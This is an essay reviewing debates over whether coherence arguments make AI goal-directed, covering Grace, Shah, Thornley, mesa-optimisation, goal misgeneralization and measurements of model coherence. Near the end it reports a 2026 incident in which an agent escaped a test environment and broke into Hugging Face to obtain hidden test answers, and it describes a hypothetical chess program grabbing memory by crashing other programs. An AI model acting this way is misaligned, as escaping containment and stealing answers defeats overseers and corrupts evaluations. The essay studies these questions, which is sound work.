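Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more cautious version of the coherence argument against Shah. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah's conclusion is too strong for two reasons. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. And whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't make it coherent.

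Her example is Alex, a creature that twitches on the ground. The 0/1 utility fits Alex's twitching perfectly. But suppose Alex twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice this and do something about it. Then Alex will probably change, and so will its behaviour.

In a more realistic case, Assistant-Bot agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. Assistant-Bot may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, its own preference for saving the owner money gives it a reason to change how it chooses.

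A preference inside a system is hard to define if it isn't just a pattern in behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

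Grace guesses that becoming more coherent usually makes a system better at pursuing its goals. It doesn't have to, because a system with a constant utility function is coherent but has nothing to pursue. Suppose a creature is indifferent about trading a red ball for any number of blue ones from ten to fifteen. It could trade fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade the red one back for ten, losing five blue balls each time. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop a new desire, such as to alternate red and blue balls in some special order. With a fixed rate it wastes fewer balls, so it gets more of what it already wanted.

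Grace acknowledges that a system can have odd preferences and no internal reason to change them. For example, a creature that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent.

### Where the force runs out

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah said he had never denied that a system with goals has a reason to become coherent, only that a machine must have goals because it is intelligent. Grace then contrasted weak goals, which may be no more than an occasional drive, with strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. She restated the argument about advanced AI like this:

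1. We will build superintelligent machines.
2. They will have at least weak goals.
3. Anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and so to have strong goals.
4. So we will have superintelligent machines with strong goals.

Shah thought the third step made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. He considered the second step relatively weak, because it doesn't follow from mathematics or logic. For example, he thought a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions by applying stored knowledge) might not care about anything.

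Grace pictured a range from no goals to strong goals, and defended the idea that a force pulls systems towards the strong end. She thought the force probably didn't exist for systems with no goals at all, such as rocks, and Shah agreed. Neither knew whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals or only when the system is already close to having strong ones.

Strong goals needn't be single-minded. One commenter pointed out that obsession and addiction are very directed but haven't come to dominate among intelligent animals, which pursue several goals at once and often settle for less than the maximum of each. But a utility function can give weight to several things, as a shopper's does when she wants both apples and pears. Strong goals require that she doesn't keep changing how many apples a pear is worth to her.

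AI Impacts lists four conditions a system must meet to make itself coherent. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the logical relation among all of its preferences. It must stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of that loss must motivate it to become coherent. It must also be able to change its preferences. The mouse with circular food preferences probably can't detect the inconsistency, and may not be able to change its preferences either. People do better, but many still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem.

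Even a system that meets all these conditions may find an easier solution than becoming coherent. Another commenter suggested that it might block one particular money pump and then have less reason to change anything else. For example, the pizza diner could refuse to take back any slice she has already given up. She would stop losing cents but still have circular preferences.

AI Impacts allows that the pressure to become more coherent may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the different and more limited claim that strong enough optimisation should remove the inconsistencies that people can easily predict. Inconsistencies too subtle for us to spot could remain.

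### An apple at two prices

Grace has also raised a puzzle about whether an incoherent creature has any reason to become more coherent. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however much of each it has. It can swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar through trades it doesn't mind. It can also make the trades in reverse and turn $1 into $2.

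It can repeat such trades to get from any number of apples and dollars to any other, provided it never starts or ends with nothing. For example, it can sell two apples for $4 and spend the $4 on four apples. So it is implicitly indifferent between two apples and four, and between every other pair of bundles. The same problem affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also two. Grace compares this to logic, where a contradiction implies every statement.

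From the creature's point of view, it isn't obvious that losing a dollar is bad, since the loss is equivalent to two trades that it was fine with. It has no obvious reason to correct the trades rather than its dislike of losing money. If it can value anything at any amount, it can judge either more or less coherence to be an improvement. Grace notes that slightly inconsistent people don't think they are indifferent between everything, and that they seem to become more consistent over time. She asked for an explanation that would also apply to unfamiliar minds. In her essay on the force, she assumes that incoherent creatures have a reason to become more coherent, but says in a note that this isn't clear to her.

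Part of the answer may be that the creature also prefers $2 to $1 when it compares them directly. Without that preference, there would be nothing wrong with ending up a dollar short. But this preference is one of three conflicting attitudes, and the creature could become consistent by dropping any of them. If it stops being indifferent between an apple and $2, it has a single price for apples and will get more of what it wants. If it stops preferring more money to less, it can end up indifferent between everything, which is also consistent but would leave it with no more goals than the rock.

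Coherence alone doesn't determine how the creature should change. That depends on how it revises its preferences when they conflict. Someone who notices that she has paid a dollar for nothing usually regrets the trades rather than concluding that she never cared about the dollar. If most systems with weak goals respond similarly, Grace's force pushes them in the direction she says it does. But we would have to check how each kind of system works.

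### Thornley's collector

The creature with the apples is indifferent in too many ways. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a system can instead have too few preferences for any utility function to represent it, and still never lose anything by its own standards. His argument concerns completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

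Consider a collector and three options:

- A: a Fabergé egg and a dollar.
- A-minus: the same egg without the dollar.
- B: her long-lost wedding album.

The collector prefers A to A-minus, but she has no preference between the album and either of them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, whereas an extra dollar doesn't settle the collector's choice between the egg and the album. So she isn't indifferent between them, and Thornley calls her lack of preference a preferential gap.

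No utility function represents her preferences. If we treat the gaps as ties, B must have the same utility as both A and A-minus. A and A-minus must then have equal utility, but she prefers A to A-minus.

She seems open to a money pump. Suppose she has A and knows she can swap it for B, and then swap B for A-minus. She may make both swaps, because she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus. She would then end up with A-minus, having given up a dollar for nothing.

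Thornley's solution is a rule that she should never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has swapped A for B, she keeps B, because A-minus is worse than A. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, since she never preferred A-minus to B.

In other cases, the rule could force her to act against a preference only if she had failed to look ahead. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and a third option, C. The rule makes her act against a preference only if it excludes B for being worse than A, and C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, so she would have kept A if she had looked ahead. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can predict her own later choices. Thornley says that if she lacks that knowledge or foresight, we can blame any loss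 on that and not on her preferences.

This is compatible with Dewey's result, because the 0/1 utility still fits everything the collector does if utility can depend on her whole history. Thornley claims that no utility function over eggs and albums represents the collector's preferences, and that she has no reason to change them so that one would.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) disagrees, defending the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. He gives what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. According to one reader, the pump for completeness relies on the precautionary principle that you should avoid a situation in which you could make yourself worse off but not better off, even if the choice would be entirely yours. The reader objects that you could just choose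 well in that situation, and I agree. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they have less force if we give up completeness.

Shah objected to Thornley's title with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can take its money by leading it in a circle. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

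Yudkowsky objected that one could also say the theorems don't apply to a rock, because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of something that powerfully steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and still never loses out. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, because we can represent it as indifferent between all its options, which makes its preferences complete. The collector is a better example of what Thornley has in mind, because she wants things and would turn down A-minus if she could have A.

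### Whether the parts would strike a deal

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that systems with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close them. They treat such a system as a group of parts, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade. In their example, the parts are Wentworth and Lorell themselves, sharing a pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
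|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza half the time, which they can trade for anchovy, and an anchovy pizza the other half, which they can trade for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, they will still have anchovy half the time, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so a utility function represents their joint preferences.

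If they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, the same deal would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can avoid this by drawing lots when they sign the contract, so that David has only a one-in-three chance of losing his veto. They will then have anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, which raises each person's average by 0.25.

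Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps like these are unstable, because the parts can always gain by agreeing to fill the gaps. They point out some weaknesses in the argument. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and it assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley thinks the second point is crucial. A system that looked ahead could accept the anchovy to swap it for pepperoni, without any contract. A system that can't look ahead will never know that it missed the pepperoni, so missing it gives the system no reason to change. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won. A designer who could look ahead might still have a reason of their own to fill the gaps.

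*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley's position with theorems. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable now and chooses one that wasn't worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. An agent that plans ahead with this rule avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

One worry is that after many such choices the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set off. If the mule later comes across options it had never thought of, its earlier choices may fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that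 some will always remain.

A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this just moves all the gap-filling to the first step, when the agent picks its plan. But picking a plan isn't the same as ranking the options. If we gave a second mule of the same kind a slightly larger bale, it might still go to the water, whereas a mule that was merely indifferent would go to the larger bale.

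### When one part removes the others

One part of a system might also impose its goal on the whole without bargaining with the other parts. Omohundro says that a system's irrationality often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. Suppose a robot has one part that aims to play chess and another that aims to play checkers, and only the chess part can edit the software. The chess part might delete the checkers part, and the robot would then pursue chess consistently.

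A system with weak goals could acquire strong ones this way. But it would be the chess part that had a reason to make the change. The checkers part would have had a reason to prevent it, and it is doubtful that the robot as a whole had a reason to want it, since until then it had wanted to play both games.

The part that is removed need not have any goals. Someone who always blinks when she puts in eye drops might train herself to hold her eye open. She has a reason to suppress the reflex, even though the reflex has no reason to give way. She also has a reason to keep it for the rest of the day, because it protects her eyes. So a goal-directed part has a reason to remove only what gets in its way, and it needs some means of doing so. A rock has no goal-directed part, so it can't become an agent in this way.

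### Health points

Ngo makes a more basic objection to Grace's claim that anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser. Commenting on her essay, he said he didn't think the claim was false, but didn't know what it meant and didn't think anyone else did. If we define a utility function by behaviour alone, everything maximises one. Grace appeals instead to preferences inside the system, but when she explains what these are, she suggests that they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks this again defines preferences by behaviour.

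He compares utility to health points in computer games. A character has points, loses some when injured and dies when they reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that in certain games it is always better to have more. It would not follow that real people have health points, or that they should try to get more. We could define a person's health points as whatever inside them tends to make them die in various circumstances, but that wouldn't tell us much about health.

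Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that health points could be very useful. He said it would be a big advance if someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first was to give each a number of points, with similar injuries taking away similar numbers of points, even if nobody had yet defined "injury". Ngo agreed that health points might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he thought people would do badly if they used health points to design an artificial liver, because they would need to know about cells, tissues and metabolism. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, and need to understand concepts, instincts and desires instead.

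Another participant, Adam Shimi, thought we could keep utility functions if we used what we know about thinking to exclude the meaningless ones. Ngo doubted this, partly because early AI researchers had tried to match the concepts in people's minds to formal symbols and failed badly.

Grace's example of the parked cars is only a partial answer to Ngo. It shows that two systems can behave the same way for now but differ inside in a way that matters later. But we understand the difference because the parts of each system are people, and we already know what it is for a person to want to go swimming, so the example doesn't help us work out what to look for in a slime mould.

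I think Ngo's objection works against the claim that systems with weak goals have a reason to become expected utility maximisers, but not against a more modest one. If the pizza diner would rather keep her money, she has a reason to stop paying for the slice she started with, and we can see this without a theory of preferences. She can act on that reason by refusing one trade, without having a utility for every topping.

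## How goals arise through selection, design and training

The pizza diner has a reason to refuse a bad trade only because she already wants to keep her money. Four billion years ago nothing on Earth wanted anything, so nothing had a reason to start wanting things, but creatures with goals still appeared.

### From copying to pursuing

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, derive natural selection from the fact that living things make more things like themselves. Suppose a molecule in a pool makes copies that inherit its structure, but an occasional copying error produces a slightly different molecule. If the new kind leaves just 1 per cent more copies in each generation, then after a thousand generations it will have multiplied about 21,000 times as much as the old kind. The old kind will make up a smaller and smaller share of the pool, even though none of the original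 molecules turned into the new kind.

Natural selection requires the difference in structure to cause the difference in copying. If lightning kills the faster hares on a hill, the slower ones leave more young, but their slowness did not cause this. Symons argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that equating natural selection with mere differences in reproduction is seriously misleading. To call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it.

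Copying alone doesn't give anything a goal, but some ways of behaving lead to more copies than others. A cell that swims towards sugar, as *E. coli* does, gets more food than one that drifts. An animal with nerves can combine several signals, such as hunger and the smell of a predator. If it can also learn, it can change its habits when the food moves, and if it can predict the results of its options, it can take a route it has never tried. The learning animal is the first of these to pass the test in which an experimenter changes what its actions lead to, and to do so on its own.

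Each addition spreads only if it leads to more offspring overall, and often it doesn't. Tooby and Cosmides point out that whole kingdoms of organisms, including plants and fungi, have no brains. They think brains exist only because they regulated bodies and behaviour in ways that promoted reproduction. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to swim to a suitable rock, then breaks down most of that brain once it has settled there permanently. So a lineage can also do well by having less machinery for pursuing things.

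This is why most evolved parts have no goals. A heart's job barely changes from minute to minute, and signals from nerves and hormones are enough to adjust its rate. An eyelid has to close in about a tenth of a second, which leaves no time to compare options. A fixed rule is fast and uses few resources, and it fails only when circumstances change in ways the rule doesn't cover. Finding food is different because the food may be somewhere new every day. Tooby and Cosmides therefore say that some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, in the sense that they regulate behaviour until a state of the world they represent comes about.

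Biologists disagree about how much of this to call agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) gives the example of a hare running from a fox. Genes may make hares cautious in general, but it is far from clear that they determine which way this hare darts, and the hare had no goal of escaping this fox until the fox appeared. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that all living things can act for reasons of their own. The philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco replies that evolution supplied the goal, and that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their mental states. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for flexible behaviour.

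Mitchell and DiFrisco may be explaining different things. Selection explains why hares have machinery that produces goals when foxes appear, while that machinery and the fox together explain why a particular hare is trying to reach a particular hedge. We can test whether the hare is trying to reach the hedge by blocking its way and seeing whether it finds another.

Animals' behaviour can also redirect their evolution. If some members of a species start eating a new plant, their descendants may evolve to digest it better. Biologists call this "behavioral drive", according to Quanta Magazine.

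### Why organisms don't aim at fitness

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and because it works by feedback, it looks a little like the pursuit of a goal. Tooby and Cosmides think that attributing this goal to organisms confuses the process of selection with its products. Organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors, whether or not those adaptations still work.

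In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age, and as adults they tended to have no sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that uses close contact in the first few years of life as a cue of kinship and reduces sexual attraction in response. Among our ancestors, children who grew up that closely were often siblings, and inbreeding harmed their offspring. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners.

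The people involved presumably knew that they weren't related. If their goal had been to have descendants, that knowledge should have removed the aversion, just as a mouse that wants cheese changes direction when it learns that the cheese has moved. The aversion stayed, so it looks more like the thermostat's rule than the mouse's goal.

A researcher who wanted to defend the idea that people maximise fitness could propose a hidden advantage in avoiding childhood playmates as mates, for example that strangers are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides complain that such explanations are always possible if one may keep adding circumstances until the behaviour seems to increase fitness. This resembles the 0/1 utility, since in both cases someone adjusts the description until whatever happened comes out best. But fitness is harder to adjust, because we can measure it by counting children.

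*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* similarly argues that people regularly trade off spreading their genes against other things they want, such as art and fine food. Someone may go to a concert with no thought of descendants, and would still consider the evening well spent if it didn't lead to any.

One online critic objected that calling organisms "adaptation executers" is like calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction executer, since Deep Blue maximises the expected value of its positions by executing instructions. The critic is right that a system can do both. But Deep Blue's instructions include a step that scores positions, and changing the scoring would change how it plays. A hare has no comparable step that scores its expected number of descendants.

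*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* treats the difference as one of description length. It defines a system's "telos" as the number of bits saved by describing the system's behaviour in terms of a goal. This description must include both the utility function and the bits needed to pick out the system's behaviour from all the behaviours that the function allows. A constant utility function is short to describe, but it allows every behaviour, so picking out the right one takes nearly as many bits as describing the behaviour directly, and the saving disappears.

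By this measure, a machine that would do anything to make paperclips has an enormous telos, and a pocket calculator has almost none. The essay places people somewhere in between, which seems plausible, though nobody has measured the saving for a person.

### Why people build agents

A designer can give a machine a goal in an afternoon and has a reason for doing so, though it may not be a good one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people might do better to build tools instead of machines with goals. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides what to do.

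The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), and its argument is partly economic. If a person has to approve each action, the system can act only as fast as the person can read. A firm whose software trades shares directly will beat one whose software sends recommendations to a human trader, so competition pushes firms to remove the human.

Systems that choose their own actions also learn better, because they can decide what to observe and what to compute. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of a thousand temperatures at which a reaction starts. A program that picks its own experiments can begin in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs ten experiments. A program that only receives results from randomly chosen temperatures has to wait until those results include both the right temperature and the one just below it, which takes 1,500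 experiments on average.

In the chemistry example, the program chooses the most informative temperature to test, but it needn't have any goal beyond the next measurement, so the example supports less than it might seem to. Gwern's learning argument gives people a reason to build systems that act. The economic argument is more relevant to long-term goals because it favours letting those systems act for longer without supervision.

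Shah discussed the economic argument in *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019). *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* had dealt with what follows from a theorem and left open what people are likely to build. Shah took the economic argument seriously but doubted it was decisive. People want their goals achieved, but it doesn't follow that the machine must have those goals. The machine might instead follow human norms, or do what its user would approve of at each step.

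Shah and Kosoy later argued about Google Maps. Shah said that it plans, yet doesn't try to acquire resources or stop anyone from switching it off. Kosoy replied that it plans only within a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model implies that resources are useful. She also doubted that it matters whether people or the machine carry out the plan. She argued that people who follow a plan they can't understand have become an extension of the machine, while people who can understand it could check it and then let the machine carry it out.

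Kosoy seems right that blindly following a plan gives people little protection. But a system doesn't seek resources just because its model implies that they are useful. A route planner could represent the fact that a bigger computer would find better routes and still only print routes. Shah has since moved part of the way towards her conclusion. He came to think that reinforcement learning with large neural networks was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had expected. This made goal-directed systems seem more likely to him, though he didn't think it was clear that such training leads to them.

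K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed a different alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to consist of many services, such as translating a document or checking the design of a bridge, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service could develop new services, so the whole system could become extremely capable without any single agent running it. Drexler also argues that the whole system needn't maximise a utility function even if every part does, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents.

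Gwern's economic argument applies to Drexler's services because somebody has to decide which service to call next, and a firm saves money by automating that decision. By 2026 companies were building AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, as we would expect from Gwern's argument. Drexler could still point out that a long task has limits, and that a system can stop when the bridge is finished.

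### What training leaves behind

Engineers train most modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They start with a neural network of random numbers, measure how well it does a task, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the score. Unlike natural selection, this changes one network many times instead of replacing it with others, so a network that begins with no goals can itself end up pursuing one. This is about as close as anything comes to a rock becoming an agent, and here too the network had no reason to become one. The engineers had a reason to change it, but that reason may have been only to improve its score.

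In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is one such search. If the trained network also performs one, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

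They expected this mainly where tasks are varied. A short search procedure can then replace a very long table of moves, as with the maze-solver, and training tends to favour short, general solutions. Limits on computation time instead favour memorised responses, which take fewer steps than a search.

The objective inside a network need not match the score it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated something like this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the network still steered the character skilfully to the far right and often ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward favoured neither. The experiment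 doesn't establish that the network searched for ways to reach a goal, since it could have been following a rule such as "keep right and avoid the obstacles".

Chess provides better evidence of learned search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the activity linked to the destination square of that later move disrupted the network's choice of move. So at least one network has learned to do something like looking ahead without being programmed to, which counts in its favour on the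 test by internal workings. This doesn't show that the network compares many lines of play, as the full program does.

If a network contains an explicit objective, that objective is unlikely to be the 0/1 utility, as *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* says. A utility function that a system stores has to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

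Training can also produce behaviour that looks goal-directed in a system that has no such goal. One commenter on Shah's essay said that chess programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Another described how a chess program might learn to do this without representing the other programs at all. If it explores so many moves that the computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down another program to make room. The chess program then has more memory, evaluates its positions better and wins more often, so training strengthens its habit of exploring widely early in the game. The scenario is hypothetical, but the commenter compared it to a real case in which a program evolved to play noughts and crosses on a board so large that its opponents crashed.

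### Whether training removes strange preferences

A comment posted under the same essay in 2026 argues that Shah's reasoning misses how the coherence argument works in practice. Training usually grades a system on later outcomes, so one that pays to trade in a circle, as the pizza diner does, gets a worse grade than one that makes no trades. Training would remove this behaviour even if an observer could describe it as a preference for a history with exactly those trades in it, just as it would remove a preference for running in circles and wasting energy. On this view, evolution has done the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they rank their desires.

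The comment's example is an incident from July 2026. An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face to obtain the test's hidden answers, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the commenter, a system with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

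One respondent accepts the argument about training but denies that it refutes Shah. To conclude that a very capable system will be dangerous, one needs a reason to think that it cares about outcomes, as well as an argument about what a system that cares about outcomes would do. Shah's point was that the reason can't be left out. Training on outcomes may supply it, but then it comes from training rather than from the theorems that people had expected to provide it. The respondent strongly expects future powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, for this and other reasons, but knows of no proof that they must.

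The reply seems correct. The pressure from training also differs from Grace's force, which comes from the system's own goals and so, as AI Impacts says, needs some minimal goal-directedness to begin with. Training can remove circular trades from a network that has no goals, just as frost can remove plants that flower too early.

But training removes only what lowers the grade. If the trades cost nothing, a system that trades in circles gets the same grade as one that doesn't. If the graders mark down lies in the working even when the final answer is right, they are selecting partly for how the system got there, so training could in principle produce a preference over histories, such as an aversion to lying. The commenter's argument therefore works well against preferences that waste something the graders count, but less well against preferences over histories in general.

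Training can remove a behaviour without installing a preference. After enough training, a network may avoid circular trades because it ranks the options, or just because it has learned a rule against taking back what it has given up. To tell which, we would need to offer it trades unlike those in training.

### Models of the world without goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether people could have a system's knowledge without its goals. It proves a theorem that links the two. Suppose an agent accepts instructions to reach various goals, some of which take many steps, and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can watch its choices can then work out, at least approximately, how its environment behaves.

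The method is to have the agent bet on outcomes. Suppose a lever works 70 per cent of the time, and we want to learn this from an agent that already acts well. We let it choose between two goals for the next hundred pulls: that the lever works more than *k* times, or that it works at most *k* times. A good agent picks the first goal when *k* is small and switches to the second when *k* reaches about 70, which reveals the probability. Longer series of pulls give a more precise answer, so an agent that can handle longer goals must in effect have a more accurate model. The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals cover only the next step.

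The theorem assumes an agent that can already pursue goals and concludes that it has a model. It does not support the converse, that anything with a good enough model will start to pursue goals. For example, an encyclopaedia could state that a particular lever works 70 per cent of the time without preferring that it work more or less often.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rely on this possibility in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories that might explain observations and another that answers questions by weighing those theories by their probability. The system would estimate the probability of a statement without trying to make it true. They hope it could help researchers and act as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any proposed action it estimates is too likely to cause harm.

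A prediction can change the outcome it describes. If people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Training a system on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore reward self-fulfilling ones, even if nobody intended this. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen if its answer had no effect. That removes the incentive if the training follows this rule, but the forecast will be wrong whenever people's response to it changes the outcome.

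The other difficulty is that anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next and then doing it. Gwern's economic argument suggests that someone would do this, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system. The user supplies the goal, as a driver does with Google Maps, but a loop that runs unattended for a month still behaves like an agent.

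*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* also expresses hope that intelligence can be separated from goals. It cites the claim that human abstract thought happens mainly in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while motor control and the pursuit of reward happen elsewhere. This is poor evidence, because the neocortex includes areas that plan and control movement. A calculator is a better example of intelligence without goals, though its intelligence is very limited.

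### Whether models are becoming more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coherence directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models of different sizes which of two outcomes they preferred, with outcomes ranging from gifts of money to events in world politics. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

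They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the models didn't always give the same answer, each utility was a bell curve and not a single number, and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* was

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the centre of the curve, σ² its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the centres are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

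Larger models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences among three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did so in under 1 per cent of cases. Random choices between each pair would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average value of its prizes. When the experimenters asked open questions instead of offering pairs, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

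The low rate of circular preferences is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would never form a circle and would fit a utility function perfectly, much like Shah's agent that always takes the action starting with "A". The lottery results are better evidence, because an alphabetical rule would put the value of a lottery near the average of its prizes only by chance. The open questions, where the fit was loosest, are better still, because the model has to apply its preferences in a new setting.

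A model's choices also depend on how the question is presented. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, gave an earlier OpenAI model a series of budgets to spend at different prices and checked its purchases for the kind of conflict found in the shopper's receipts. The model was more consistent than people who did the same tasks, but its consistency fell when they described the prices in an unusual way. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to surveys about cultural values shifted a lot with formatting details that shouldn't matter. If a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the layout of the question, a utility function fitted to its answers describes the model together with that layout.

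Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used a different notion of coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times and divided the models' errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. A thermostat that always keeps a room two degrees too warm has only bias, and looks as if it is pursuing the wrong temperature. One that is two degrees too warm half the time and two degrees too cold the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error due to variance.

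In tests on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent on the hardest. A further experiment trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. The larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to head for it steadily.

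These results count against the idea that a more capable system will automatically act as if it had one fixed aim. But a share can rise while the thing itself falls, as in this invented example:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Larger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The larger model counts as more incoherent, even though its answers vary less and are closer to the truth. Similarly, a chess master's rare blunders may follow no pattern, but that doesn't suggest the master has stopped trying to win.

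*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act inconsistently during a long task. Both studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, and we can't tell from either trend how far it will continue.

In an online discussion of whether capable systems must become coherent, one participant doubted it because people pursue capability and coherence in different ways. They read books and make money to become more capable, but they try to become more coherent by going for long walks and thinking about what they really want. Another participant answered that tasks require coherence, regardless of what minds are like. A system that keeps changing its mind can't finish a project that takes months, so companies that want such projects done will select against it.

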